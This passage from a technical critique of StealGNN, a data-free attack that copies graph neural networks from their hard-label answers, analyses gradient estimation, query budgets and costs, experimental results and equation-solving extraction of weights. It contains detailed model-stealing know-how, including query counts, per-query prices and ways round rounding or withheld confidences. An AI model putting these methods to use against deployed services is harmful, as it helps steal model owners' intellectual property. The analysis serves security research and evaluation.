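Zhuang and colleagues try to get around this with label smoothing, which replaces the 1 for the predicted class with a slightly smaller number and the 0s with slightly larger ones. A hard label of (1, 0) might become (0.95, 0.05). But the attacker smooths the labels after the victim model returns them, so two graphs with the same hard labels also get the same smoothed labels, and the difference between their labels is still zero.

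A small example shows what this does to the estimate. Suppose a node has one feature, $x$, and no neighbours. The victim's probability for class P is $\sigma(2x)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic sigmoid, so its label is P whenever $x$ is positive. The surrogate's probability for P is $\sigma(2x - 1)$, so its label switches to P only above 0.5. At $x = 0.3$ the victim's label is P, with a probability of 0.65, and the surrogate's is Q, with a probability of 0.40 for P. The attacker raises $x$ by $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and divides the change in cross-entropy by 0.001. Repeating the calculation with one model's output held fixed gives the part of the slope that comes from the other model:

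| Answer the attacker uses | Label at 0.300 | Label at 0.301 | Slope of the cross-entropy | Surrogate's part | Victim's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft label | (0.6457, 0.3543) | (0.6461, 0.3539) | −0.31 | −0.49 | 0.18 |
| Hard label | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | −1.20 | −1.20 | 0 |
| Smoothed hard label | (0.95, 0.05) | (0.95, 0.05) | −1.10 | −1.10 | 0 |

With a soft label, the victim's response cancels more than a third of the surrogate's, but with a hard label, smoothed or not, the entire slope comes from the surrogate. The attacker has the surrogate's weights, so they could have computed that slope exactly without extra queries.

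The exception is a step that crosses the victim's decision boundary. At $x = 0.0005$ the victim's label is P, and after a step of 0.001 downwards it is Q. The cross-entropy falls from 1.31 to 0.31, and dividing by the step size gives a slope of about 1,000, compared with −1.46 for a step the other way. This large slope contains information about the boundary. If $x$ were spread evenly between −1 and 1, one step in 2,000 would cross the boundary, and the average contribution would be about 0.5, which is similar in size to the ordinary slopes. An attacker with millions of queries could therefore learn something from hard labels.

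StealGNN makes too few comparisons for that. Over the whole attack, Type I compares 100,000 pairs of node labels (100 rounds, two generator updates, two directions and 250 nodes). A random step of length 0.001 through 358,250 dimensions moves a node about 0.0000017 towards or away from a given boundary. With nodes as dense around the boundary as in the example, fewer than one label would change on average during the entire attack. This assumes that $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, as in both image attacks, because Zhuang and colleagues describe it only as small. A much larger step would cross more boundaries but make the estimate of the surrogate's slope less accurate.

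Type I should therefore behave almost exactly like Type II, which uses only the surrogate's gradient. How closely they match depends on what the attacker estimates. The paper's formula applies the finite difference to the whole loss, which would make Type I a very noisy version of Type II. Elsewhere, the paper describes passing gradients back through the surrogate and estimating only the victim's share. That share is nearly always zero, so the two types would be nearly identical except for Type I's extra queries to the victim. Their reported scores are close, but that alone is weak evidence that they behave alike, because a generator that hardly affected the result would produce the same pattern.

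### Type II: using the surrogate's gradient alone

In Type II, the attacker submits the generated graph once, treats the victim's labels as constants and computes the gradient through the surrogate. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu) had already used a surrogate's gradients in place of the victim's on image models. Its surrogate reached 84.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from hard labels with about 8 million queries.

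However, Sanyal and colleagues trained their generator to imitate a set of unrelated or synthetic images and to cover all classes equally. They used the copy's gradients only to balance the classes. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) objects that even synthetic pictures of coloured shapes break the data-free setting. Type II uses no such images, but its generator seeks disagreement, so Sanyal and colleagues' results don't directly support the Type II method.

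Relying on the surrogate's gradient could be a problem at the start of training, when the surrogate is random and its gradient contains no information about the victim. Truong and colleagues cite earlier distillation research that considered the teacher's gradient essential at that stage. Zhuang and colleagues also expect Type II to transfer knowledge more slowly than Type I at first, but recommend it when the service limits queries.

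The one-feature example suggests that this problem is less serious than it looks. At $x = 0.3$ the victim's label is P, and the surrogate's loss grows as $x$ falls, so the generator pushes $x$ down towards zero. Once $x$ is negative, the victim's label changes to Q. The surrogate's loss then grows as $x$ rises, so the generator pushes $x$ back up. The node ends up hovering around the victim's decision boundary because the labels change from step to step, and the attacker never has to estimate the victim's gradient.

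If the random surrogate started with the classes swapped, the same rule would push $x$ further into the victim's P region, where the surrogate would be confidently wrong. The victim classifies such a node easily, but the surrogate can learn a lot from it. Type II can't anticipate when a graph will cross a boundary. It detects a crossing only at the next query, and it can't favor directions in which the victim's label would stay the same.

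### Type III: setting two surrogates against each other

Type III comes from Rosenthal and colleagues. The attacker trains two surrogates on the same graphs and labels, starting from different random weights, and rewards the generator when their predictions differ:

$$L_G = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{Std}\big(P_{1,i},\, P_{2,i}\big)$$

$P_{1,i}$ and $P_{2,i}$ are the two surrogates' predicted probabilities for node $i$, $N$ is the number of nodes, and Std is the standard deviation, which for two numbers is half the difference between them. If one surrogate gives class P a probability of 0.7 and the other gives it 0.4, the standard deviation is 0.15. Some software divides the difference by $\sqrt{2}$ instead of 2, which changes only the scale.

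When two surrogates assign different labels to a node, at least one label must differ from the victim's, so the victim's label will correct at least one mistake. The attacker can compute the generator's loss and its gradient from the surrogates alone, so updating the generator requires no queries and all of them go toward training the surrogates.

The standard deviation, however, measures differences in confidence rather than in label. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.65 for P produce the same reward as 0.65 and 0.35, but in the first case both surrogates choose P, so the query may correct nothing. The loss also does not reward a graph on which both surrogates make the same mistake. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that training could get stuck if the surrogates agreed completely on wrong answers, but this did not happen in their experiments.

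On the image dataset CIFAR-10, the method needed about 3.1 million soft-label queries to match the 88.1% accuracy that Truong and colleagues had reached with 20 million. With hard labels, it reached 87.9% on CIFAR-10 after 8 million queries and 62.0% on CIFAR-100 after 10 million. Sanyal and colleagues' method reached 43.6% on CIFAR-100.

The final copy averages the probabilities of both surrogates, and averaging two models often helps a little by itself. In Rosenthal and colleagues' hard-label tests, the pair scored 0.6 percentage points higher than the individual copies on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 points higher on CIFAR-100. Part of Type III's small overall lead in StealGNN's experiments could have the same cause. Anyone testing that would have to give Types I and II a second surrogate as well.

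StealGNN adopts the two surrogates from Rosenthal and colleagues' attack but omits two other parts of it. One is a class diversity loss, $\sum_k \omega_k \log \omega_k$, where $\omega_k$ is the average probability that the surrogates assign to class $k$ over a batch of queries. With two classes, the loss is 0 if every query falls in the same class and −0.69 if the queries are split evenly, so lowering it spreads the queries across classes.

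In experience replay, the attacker stores old queries with their labels and trains the copy on them again. Kariyappa and colleagues found that replay raised the copy's accuracy by 7.3% on average, without requiring extra queries. Algorithm 1 trains the copy on each graph once and then discards the graph. *CaBaGe* (2024), which attacks image models, uses a replay scheme that balances the classes and several generators instead of one. At the larger query budget that Rosenthal and colleagues used, it beat their best hard-label accuracy by 1.35% on CIFAR-10 and 5.73% on CIFAR-100. It also adds an output to the copy whenever the victim returns a new label, so the attacker doesn't need to know the number of classes in advance.

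### How many answers the attack uses

Zhuang and colleagues give the total number of queries as 100, but they describe each query as including two generator updates and five surrogate updates, which makes it a round of training. Even if the attacker submitted only one 250-node graph per round and used it for all seven updates, the victim would return 25,000 node labels, ten times the 2,485 nodes in the version of Cora they used.

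Algorithm 1, however, generates a new graph for every update. By Kariyappa and colleagues' rule for counting queries, Type I then uses $n_G(m+1) + n_S$ graphs per round, because each generator update needs the victim's labels for the original graph and for $m = 2$ perturbed ones. Type II generator updates need labels only for the original graph, and Type III needs them only to train the surrogates.

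| Attack | Graphs per generator update | Graphs per round | Graphs in 100 rounds | Node labels | Multiple of Cora's nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | 3 | 2 × 3 + 5 = 11 | 1,100 | 275,000 | 111 |
| Type II | 1 | 2 × 1 + 5 = 7 | 700 | 175,000 | 70 |
| Type III | 0 | 5 | 500 | 125,000 | 50 |

The figure for Type III is based on the paper's text. The pseudocode also applies an ordinary generator update in Type III, but doesn't show how the attacker would compute it. If that update needed the victim's labels, the total would be higher.

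The three attacks use 5 to 11 times as many labels as the 25,000 that 100 queries of 250 nodes would suggest. Type I also wastes labels, because 100,000 of its 275,000 belong to slightly perturbed graphs and almost always repeat the label the attacker already has. Only 45% of its graphs train the surrogate, compared with 71% for Type II and 100% for Type III. Comparing the three types after 100 rounds favours Type I because it gets more than twice as many labels as Type III.

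Whether these totals are large depends on the victim. On Cora, the victim was trained on 140 labelled papers, so the attacker uses hundreds of times as many labels as the owner did. Song and colleagues' criticism that this kind of attack needs a massive query budget is fair in that case. But the totals are the same regardless of the size of the victim's graph, and for OGB-Arxiv, which has 169,343 nodes, 125,000 labels is fewer than one per node.

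The cost depends on what the service charges for. Rosenthal and colleagues estimate that 20 million queries to an image service could cost up to $100,000, or half a cent each. At that price, Type III would cost $625 and Type I $1,375 if the service billed by node, or $2.50 and $5.50 if it billed by submitted graph.

None of these totals includes tuning. Truong and colleagues admit that their own budgets also leave it out, and warn that accuracy can be sensitive to the settings. An attacker has to run another full attack for every threshold or graph size they try. A data-free attacker would also struggle to tell which attempt worked best, because they have no real graphs to test the copies on.

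### How far the generator can move

Zhuang and colleagues train both models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient so that the weight usually moves by no more than about the learning rate per step, however large the gradient is. The surrogate's learning rate is 0.001, so 500 steps can move each of its weights by up to about 0.5, which is plenty for training a small network.

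The generator's learning rate is 0.000001. It takes 200 steps in 100 rounds, so each of its weights can move by about 0.0002 if every step goes in the same direction, and by less otherwise. A common way of initialising a layer with 256 inputs draws its weights from between −0.0625 and 0.0625, so the largest likely change is 0.3% of the largest possible initial weight.

Small changes to many weights can add up. If the generator's last layer had 256 inputs with an average value of 0.4, and all 256 of a feature's weights shifted by 0.0002 in the most helpful direction, the feature would change by $256 \times 0.0002 \times 0.4 \approx 0.02$ before the tanh. The features would typically have a magnitude of around 0.4. The earlier layers shift too, but all the features share them, so they can't move each feature in its own best direction. If the attacker trained the learned adjacency matrix at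 the same rate, its entries would also finish within about 0.0002 of their starting values.

Truong and colleagues also trained their generator with Adam, but with an initial learning rate of 0.0005. Their budget of 20 million queries allowed about 11,000 generator steps. Given the scheduled reductions in the learning rate, each weight could move by about 1 in total, around 5,000 times as far as in StealGNN.

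If StealGNN's settings are as stated, its generator hardly learns. The surrogate would train on several hundred graphs from a practically fixed random network, with all the variety coming from the noise. This would explain why the three types score so similarly, since they differ mainly in how they update the generator.

It would not explain why, in another of Zhuang and colleagues' results, graphs from a generator they never updated produced much worse surrogates. It also does not fit easily with Song and colleagues' description of such training as unstable. The printed learning rate could be a mistake, the generator could have taken more steps than the paper states, or the random baseline could have differed in some other way. Comparing the generator's output for the same noise before and after the 200 steps would show whether it had learned anything.

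## What the first data-free experiments found

Zhuang and colleagues tested StealGNN on three citation graphs (Cora, PubMed and OGB-Arxiv), where the model predicts each paper's subject, and on Computers, where it predicts each product's category.

| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Labelled training nodes | GCN victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,485 | 5,069 | 7 | 140 | 3 layers, 128 units |
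| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,324 | 3 | 60 | 2 layers, 256 units |
| Computers | 13,381 | 245,778 | 10 | 200 | 2 layers, 256 units |
| OGB-Arxiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 40 | about 90,000 | 3 layers, 256 units |

The victims were GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE models that returned only hard labels. For each graph and architecture, the researchers tried victims with one to five layers and 16 to 256 hidden units, and kept the one with the highest test accuracy. The surrogate in the main experiments was a two-layer GCN with 256 hidden units. The researchers ran every attack five times, mostly in the inductive setting.

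The experiments compared the attack with two baselines. In the first, the surrogate trains on the victim's outputs for real training data. In the second, it trains on random graphs from a generator that the attacker never updates.

The paper's main tables give the accuracy gap between each surrogate and its victim in brackets, but several of these gaps don't match the victim accuracies in the appendix. For link prediction on Cora, for example, the brackets imply a GAT victim with 89.68% accuracy, but the appendix lists 84.24%. The absolute accuracies are therefore safer to use than the gaps.

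### Copies of the GCN victims

Of the nine combinations of attack type and edge construction, Type III with learned edges gave the most accurate copies of the GCN victim on all four graphs. Each cell shows accuracy and then fidelity, in percent:

| Surrogate trained on | Cora | PubMed | Computers | OGB-Arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 81.1 / 92.8 | 77.1 / 97.9 | 79.5 / 87.3 | 63.5 / 85.9 |
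| Untrained random graphs | 69.8 / 81.8 | 62.8 / 76.5 | 51.1 / 63.9 | 49.7 / 68.6 |
| Type III, learned edges | 81.3 / 93.8 | 76.9 / 95.1 | 70.2 / 83.6 | 62.9 / 80.8 |
| *Victim's own accuracy* | *80.6* | *76.8* | *80.6* | *66.8* |

On Cora, the copy made without data was as accurate as the victim model and matched its predictions on 93.8% of test nodes, slightly more than the copy made with real data did.

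The real-data baseline may be harder to match than it looks. If "real training data" means the labelled nodes, a Cora victim that has learned its 140 training labels will return those labels, so the attacker repeats the victim's own training. That would explain the 97.9% fidelity on PubMed, where the victim and the surrogate also have the same architecture. The data-free copy of the Cora victim would then be about as close to the original as a model retrained on the same data.

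Computers is the clear failure, with a copy ten points less accurate than the victim. The same surrogate reached 79.5% with real data, so it can learn the task, and the problem must lie in the invented graphs. Zhuang and colleagues don't explain the gap.

The results for untrained random graphs, which Zhuang and colleagues call "noticeably inferior", are more surprising than the paper suggests. The queries were noise passed through an untrained network, yet the victim's answers were enough for 64% to 82% fidelity. On Cora, fidelity was slightly higher than the 79.0% that Wu and colleagues got with a labelled shadow graph and no queries. The comparison is rough because the victims and data splits differ, but it suggests that a victim's answers to random queries can be as useful to an attacker as good data without queries.

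The full attack reduces the share of nodes on which the copy and the victim differ from 18.2% to 6.2% on Cora and from 31.4% to 19.2% on OGB-Arxiv. It is unclear how much of this reduction comes from training the generator, because the kind of edges in the random graphs isn't reported, and very dense graphs would have done badly with any features. Freezing the generator in each of the nine attacks would have separated the effect of training from the effect of the edges, which matters because the paper's generator learning rate is so low.

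### What edges and attack types contribute

Zhuang and colleagues call the learned adjacency matrix the most effective of the three edge constructions. Averaging their results for the GCN victim over the three attack types gives the following accuracy and fidelity:

| Edges | Cora | PubMed | Computers | OGB-Arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-loops only | 80.4 / 93.3 | 75.5 / 90.2 | 69.5 / 82.3 | 60.9 / 82.3 |
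| Cosine similarity | 80.6 / 93.4 | 76.6 / 94.8 | 69.8 / 83.1 | 62.0 / 81.1 |
| Learned matrix | 81.1 / 93.8 | 76.8 / 95.3 | 70.0 / 83.3 | 62.4 / 80.9 |

The learned matrix gives higher accuracy in every case, but by less than two points. Fidelity measures how often a copy agrees with the victim, and here the learned matrix clearly beats self-loops only on PubMed, where the gap nearly disappears in the Type III attack (95.1% against 94.5%). On OGB-Arxiv, the self-loop copies have the highest fidelity.

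A surrogate trained on self-loop graphs, where no node has neighbours, still works on test nodes that are real papers with citations. This is because a GCN applies the same weights to a node's own features and to its neighbours' features.

On Cora and PubMed, self-loop copies of GAT and GraphSAGE victims also came within 1.6 points of the fidelity of copies made with learned edges, or exceeded it. On Computers, self-loop copies of those two architectures had 4 to 8 points less fidelity than copies made with learned edges. Products in that graph have far more neighbours than papers do in Cora and PubMed, so a victim's treatment of neighbours affects more of its predictions.

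The choice between Types I, II and III made even less difference. With learned edges and a GCN victim, their accuracies on Cora were 80.9%, 81.1% and 81.3%, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3 points between runs. On PubMed the three were within 0.11 points of each other. On Computers they differed by 0.6 points, which is less than Type I's standard deviation of 2.5 points. Type III led convincingly only on OGB-Arxiv, with 62.9% against 61.8% for Type I.

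Type III was somewhat more accurate than Type I on these three graphs, but Type I had slightly higher fidelity, agreeing with the victim more often on Cora (94.0% against 93.8%), PubMed (96.0% against 95.1%) and OGB-Arxiv (81.0% against 80.8%). The paper's conclusion that Type III is superior rests on accuracy, so it applies to theft rather than reconnaissance.

### Copies of better victims

One of the paper's smaller experiments may be its best evidence that the attack copies the victim. Zhuang and colleagues retrained the GCN victims on 60% of each graph's nodes, kept 20% for validation and tested on the rest. On PubMed, this raised the number of labelled training papers from 60 to nearly 12,000 and the victim's accuracy from 76.8% to 89.6%. The Type III copy's accuracy rose from 76.9% to 88.7%, although the attacker still had no data.

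On Cora, the victim's accuracy rose from 80.6% to 88.7% and the surrogate's from 81.3% to 88.1%. The new split also changes the test nodes, so part of the gain could come from an easier test. But a twelve-point gain is hard to explain unless the surrogate was learning what this particular victim had learned. Fidelity would have settled the question, but the paper doesn't report it for this experiment.

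A less accurate victim also yields a less accurate copy. On OGB-Arxiv, the GAT victim was 54.7% accurate, and its best copy reached 52.3%. A surrogate with the same architecture as that copy reached 62.9% when it copied the GCN victim.

### Link prediction

The link-prediction tests leave out OGB-Arxiv, which needed too much memory. For the GCN victims, the accuracies were:

| | Cora | PubMed | Computers |
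|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 89.7 | 88.1 | 93.8 |
| Copy from real data | 89.6 | 87.7 | 90.7 |
| Copy from untrained random graphs | 80.1 | 72.9 | 80.7 |
| Data-free copies, lowest to highest | 89.1–90.8 | 84.2–88.3 | 84.5–87.5 |

The results resemble those for node classification. Copies of the Cora and PubMed victims come close to their victims' accuracy, while copies of the Computers victim fall short by at least six points. Accuracies around 80% from random graphs are less impressive in link prediction, because it has only two possible answers. If half of the tested pairs are real edges, as is customary, guessing scores 50%. With random graphs, the copy of the GAT victim on PubMed scored 50.2%, no better than guessing.

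The paper reports no fidelity for link prediction, so these results show that the attacker obtained working link predictors but not how closely they imitate the victims. It also doesn't report how many node pairs the attacker queried in each generated graph. Each graph has far more pairs than nodes, so the attacker could have received many more answers than in node classification.

The contradiction between the reported victim accuracies matters most for the GAT victim on Cora. Its nine data-free copies scored between 88.7% and 89.5%, which is slightly below the victim's accuracy if the bracketed figure is right, but about five points above it if the appendix figure is right.

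### An unexplained gain in the transductive setting

Zhuang and colleagues repeated the node-classification attacks on transductive victims. The Type III attack with learned edges again copied the GCN victims well, with 83.9% accuracy and 92.8% fidelity on Cora, and 79.4% accuracy and 95.0% fidelity on PubMed. They say this confirms that the attack is versatile.

The results on the other two graphs are harder to understand. On Computers, the copy's accuracy was 83.7%, compared with 70.2% in the inductive setting, and on OGB-Arxiv its fidelity was 93.0%, compared with 80.8%. The real-data copy on Computers gained only four points between the two settings, while the attack using untrained random graphs gained 21 points and reached 72.1%, higher than the best trained attack against the inductive GCN victim.

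The attack shouldn't depend on the setting, because the attacker sends the same kind of invented graph either way. The difference must come from the victims, the test nodes or some detail of the procedure, and the paper doesn't identify which. It also lists no separate accuracies for the transductive victims, so readers can't check whether the copies matched them. Until someone explains the jump, the ten-point shortfall on Computers is weak evidence that data-free attacks have trouble with dense graphs in general.

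### When the architectures differ

An attacker normally doesn't know what kind of GNN the victim is. The main experiments already include this case, since the surrogate stayed a GCN when the victim was a GAT or GraphSAGE model. The fidelity of Type III with learned edges was:

| Victim | Cora | PubMed | Computers | OGB-Arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 93.8 | 95.1 | 83.6 | 80.8 |
| GAT | 94.1 | 92.5 | 84.7 | 79.7 |
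| GraphSAGE | 93.2 | 92.9 | 86.7 | 78.3 |

When the copy's architecture differed from the victim's, agreement between the two fell by at most about three points, and on Computers the copies of the other two architectures matched their victims more closely. Accuracy dropped more in one case, on OGB-Arxiv, where the GraphSAGE victim was the best model at 69.2% but its copy reached only 58.6%.

Zhuang and colleagues also tried all nine victim-surrogate pairings of the three architectures, using Type I with cosine edges. GCN surrogates were the most reliable across victims. Those with two layers and 256 hidden units tended to work best, while those with 16 hidden units were significantly worse copies.

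### How much real data is worth

To compare StealGNN with the attacks by Wu and colleagues, the researchers gave both either the real edges or the real node features, and StealGNN generated the other half. Only accuracy is available. The last row repeats the fully data-free result for the GCN victim:

| Attacker has | Attack | Cora | PubMed | Computers | OGB-Arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real edges | Wu and colleagues | 79.8 | 73.7 | 70.9 | 56.4 |
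| Real edges | StealGNN | 80.5 | 77.0 | 74.5 | 62.3 |
| Real features | Wu and colleagues | 79.3 | 75.2 | 69.7 | 57.5 |
| Real features | StealGNN | 81.0 | 76.9 | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Neither | StealGNN | 81.3 | 76.9 | 70.2 | 62.9 |

StealGNN outperformed the other attack in all eight comparisons, by 0.7 to 5.9 points. The paper doesn't report whether both attacks received the same number of answers, and StealGNN's repeated rounds of new graphs would normally give it many more. Part of its lead may come from a larger query budget.

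Giving StealGNN real edges or features made practically no difference on the three citation graphs, and the attack did slightly better without them on Cora and OGB-Arxiv. On Computers, real edges added 4.3 points and real features added 2.2. This supports the idea that the invented graphs miss some of that dataset's structure, although none of the methods for inventing edges closed the gap.

Zhuang and colleagues also varied the share of real training data from 0% to 100% to find how much an attacker would need to match the data-free attack. They describe the amount only as "a substantial proportion" and plot the curves without stating the percentages. The main results for the GCN victim give a rough idea. On Cora, a copy trained on all the real data was slightly less accurate than one produced by Type III with learned edges, but on Computers it was nine points more accurate.

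From this they conclude, fairly, that the generated graphs transfer valuable information, but expressing the amount of real data as a percentage of the training data is misleading. If the real data are the labelled nodes, all of them amount to 140 answers on Cora and 60 on PubMed, while the published algorithm implies 125,000 or more for the data-free attacker. The experiment therefore shows that a very large number of invented nodes can replace a small number of real ones, not that an invented node is as informative as a real one.

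### Copies that beat the original

Surrogates were more accurate than their victims in 39 of the 108 inductive node-classification results, going by the victim accuracies in the appendix. All 39 were on Cora or PubMed. The largest lead was 2.2 points, for a surrogate of the GraphSAGE victim on Cora. Against the GCN victims, the largest leads were 0.7 points on Cora and 0.1 on PubMed, which is within the variation between runs.

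Zhuang and colleagues suggest that real training data contain noise, whereas the generator produces cleaner data that suit the surrogate better. They cite Shen and colleagues in support, but the observation in that paper comes from comparing two surrogates with each other. Shen and colleagues noticed that a surrogate sometimes did better with reconstructed edges than with the real ones, and suggested that the real edges might be noisy or incomplete. Their surrogates beat the victim in only 3 of the 108 GraphSAGE-surrogate results in their main tables.

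The explanation also has a logical gap. Every label in the surrogate's training set comes from the victim. If the victim learned a wrong boundary between two classes from noisy data, its labels for clean graphs will reproduce that boundary, and the surrogate can't detect the error from clean inputs alone.

In StealGNN's own baseline, surrogates trained on real data also outperformed their victims in 5 of 12 cases, so the effect doesn't require synthetic graphs. Zhuang and colleagues had already reported in the DFAD-GNN paper that a student distilled from real graphs sometimes outperformed its teacher. *Extract the Knowledge of Graph Neural Networks and Go Beyond it* (2021) trained students on real data from Cora, PubMed and Computers, among other graphs. On Computers, the best student of a GCN teacher reached 84.4% accuracy against the teacher's 83.2%, and the best student of a GraphSAGE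 teacher reached 82.0% against 77.6%. Another student design scored only 75.8% with the same GCN teacher, so the student's architecture matters a lot.

Architecture may explain part of StealGNN's result too. On Cora, the GCN was the best of the three victims, and GCN surrogates gained most over the other two. The GAT victim there had a single layer, so it used only direct neighbours, while its two-layer copy could also use neighbours of neighbours. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved for a simple regression model that a student can beat its teacher when the student's built-in constraints suit the task better. But architecture can't explain the whole result, because on PubMed the GCN was the weakest victim, at 76.8%, and a GCN copy of the 77.1% GAT victim still reached 77.8%.

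The other likely cause is the small number of labels. A victim trained on 60 or 140 labelled nodes depends heavily on which nodes were labelled and on its random starting weights. A surrogate fitted to many of its outputs may reproduce the broad pattern and miss some of the accidental detail. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) derives a similar effect for linear regression, where the student filters out fluctuations left over from the teacher's training. Moniri and Hassani also show that a student can make up for a teacher that fits its training data too closely.

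Noise could still play a role, though not in the way Zhuang and colleagues propose. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026) shows that a student trained only on a teacher's predictions can correct some mislabelled examples without cleaner inputs, because it averages them with similar examples whose labels are right. The correction stops working as the share of wrong labels approaches one half. All three theoretical papers study much simpler models than a GNN that returns hard labels, so they show only what could have happened in the experiments.

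The results for the better-trained victims favour the small-sample explanation. When the victims were trained on 60% of the nodes, none of the 12 surrogates beat them. A larger sample from the same graph should contain about the same proportion of bad records, although each would have less influence. A more direct test would be to train several victims on different random sets of 140 Cora papers and copy each with a surrogate of the same architecture. If small samples are the cause, the copies should vary less in accuracy than the victims, and the copies of the least accurate victims should show the largest improvements.

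## Why answers about artificial graphs reveal the model's function

Zhao and colleagues wrote in their August 2025 survey of model extraction that the success of data-free attacks on GNNs "highlights the fundamental vulnerability of learned representations in graph models", and that protecting the training data may not be enough to stop these attacks. The only work they cite for this broad conclusion is StealGNN, which measured how often a copy's labels match the victim's. Labels differ from learned representations, which are the vectors a model computes for nodes before labeling them. They also use "learned representations" when describing link stealing, in which an attacker recovers private edges.

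The claim could be about the model's function, its internal vectors or its training data. The function is the best place to start, because for a small enough model we can work out exactly how much the answers reveal.

### One layer, one node at a time

The smallest GCN has a single layer whose scores go straight into softmax. For a node connected only to itself, the normalised matrix $\hat{A}$ is 1, so features $x$ produce the scores $xW$, where $W$ is the weight matrix. The model is then ordinary logistic regression. If the features are all zeros except for a 1 in position $i$ (a one-hot input), the scores are row $i$ of $W$.

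Softmax hides a little of this. Take the weights from the earlier three-node example, $W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$, and suppose the attacker submits two isolated nodes with features (1, 0) and (0, 1). The soft labels are (0.881, 0.119) and (0.119, 0.881). The logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between the two scores, so the attacker learns that P leads Q by 2 on the first node and trails by 2 on the second. Scores of (1, −1), (2, 0) and (11, 9) would all give the first answer. The attacker can simply set every score for Q to zero:

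$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ -2 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

$W'$ produces the same outputs as the victim's matrix, although the two matrices differ. In the three-node graph, the middle node's combined features were (0.816, 0.333). With $W'$, its score for P is 2 × 0.816 − 2 × 0.333 = 0.966 and its score for Q is 0. Softmax turns these into 0.72 and 0.28, which match the victim's soft label for that node. The attacker can predict the output for a connected node without ever having submitted an edge, because a GCN combines neighbours by a fixed formula with no learned parameters.

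For Cora, a one-layer GCN has 1,433 × 7 = 10,031 weights. For each one-hot node, the model returns seven probabilities that add up to 1. These determine six differences between class scores, so 1,433 nodes determine 8,598 differences. The other 1,433 numbers are constants, one per row of the weight matrix, that shift all seven scores equally and never change a prediction. If the layer also adds a bias to each class's score, one extra node with all-zero features reveals the differences between the biases. These 1,434 nodes fit into six graphs of 250 nodes.

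Any 1,433 linearly independent feature vectors, one-hot or not, give a system of equations with the same solution, and vectors of random real numbers are linearly independent with probability 1. Random inputs therefore work as queries for a linear model, which makes it less surprising that StealGNN's untrained random graphs produced usable copies.

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr et al., 2016) introduced this method as the equation-solving attack and applied it to logistic regression and neural networks. The survey by Zhao and colleagues reports that it typically needs one to four queries per parameter on linear models. The Cora example needs only about one query per seven weights because each answer contains several numbers.

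Rounding the probabilities weakens the attack but doesn't stop it. With two decimals, the first node's answer becomes 0.88 and 0.12, and the attacker computes a difference of 1.99 instead of 2. A difference of 6 would round to 1.00 and 0.00, so the attacker would learn only that the difference is large. If the service accepts fractional feature values, the attacker can submit the feature at 0.3 instead of 1, get 0.86 and 0.14, and estimate the difference as 6.05.

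### How much a hard label can carry

StealGNN's victims return only hard labels, not these probabilities. The two isolated nodes are labelled P and Q, so the attacker learns only that the first feature favours P and the second favours Q. The attacker can learn more by querying nodes with features $(a, 1-a)$. The label changes at $a = 0.5$, so the two features have equally strong and opposite effects. Ten queries, each halving the interval, locate this change to within a thousandth. However many queries the attacker makes, the overall scale of the weights stays unknown, because weights ten times as large would give the same hard label on every graph.

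A hard label with seven possible values carries at most $\log_2 7 \approx 2.81$ bits. Recording Cora's 8,598 differences at 8 bits each takes 68,784 bits, so the attacker needs at least 24,500 hard labels, 17 times the number of soft labels. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) reports that the attacks by Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries when services withheld confidence values.

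The limit of 2.81 bits applies only if the attacker considers all seven classes equally likely. Suppose the surrogate already predicts 94% of the victim's labels correctly. Even if the attacker can't guess which class to expect in the other 6% of cases, the average answer provides only about half a bit. This is the best argument for rewarding a generator for disagreement between the surrogate and the victim, since a label gives the most information where the attacker can't predict it.

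The same count shows that the attack in StealGNN's main experiment could not have recovered the victim's weights. The GCN victim for Cora had three layers of 128 units, with about 200,700 weights that normally take up 32 bits each. According to the published algorithm, the Type III attack collects 125,000 labels, which contain at most 351,000 bits, or less than two bits per weight. The copy still reached 93.8% fidelity, so most of the detail in the weights evidently has little effect on the labels the victim gives real papers. The victim's own training labels contained far less information, at most 393 bits for 140 papers. Everything else in its function came from the papers' features, the architecture, the training procedure and the random starting weights.

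### Adding layers

With more layers, an isolated node passes through a multilayer perceptron, an ordinary neural network in which each layer multiplies by a weight matrix and applies ReLU. For a two-layer GCN without biases, write the scores of an isolated node as $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(xW_1)W_2$. The scores for a whole graph are then

$$\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat{A}XW_1)\,W_2 = \hat{A}\,f(\hat{A}X)$$

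where $f$ acts on each row separately. The victim in effect averages the features over each neighbourhood, applies the perceptron, and averages the results. An attacker who knew $f$ exactly could calculate the answer for any graph without knowing $W_1$ or $W_2$. The missing constant in soft labels does no harm here either, because it still shifts every class's score by the same amount after averaging.

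Recovering $f$ exactly is harder than solving one set of linear equations. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning its input space divides into regions and the network is linear within each. Direct extraction methods locate the borders between regions and work out the weights from them. Jagielski and colleagues used this approach to extract networks that agreed with the originals on 100% of test samples.

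In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2020) produced copies whose outputs differed from the original's by at most $2^{-45}$ on all but about a billionth of inputs. For some of those networks, their procedure for matching the copy's weights to the original's still failed, so copying a network's function, even this precisely, is not the same as copying its weights.

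StealGNN trains its copies instead of solving for their parameters. Jagielski and colleagues concluded that a copy obtained by training can't reach perfect fidelity, because they found that small random differences in a graphics processor's calculations were enough to prevent two training runs from producing identical models.

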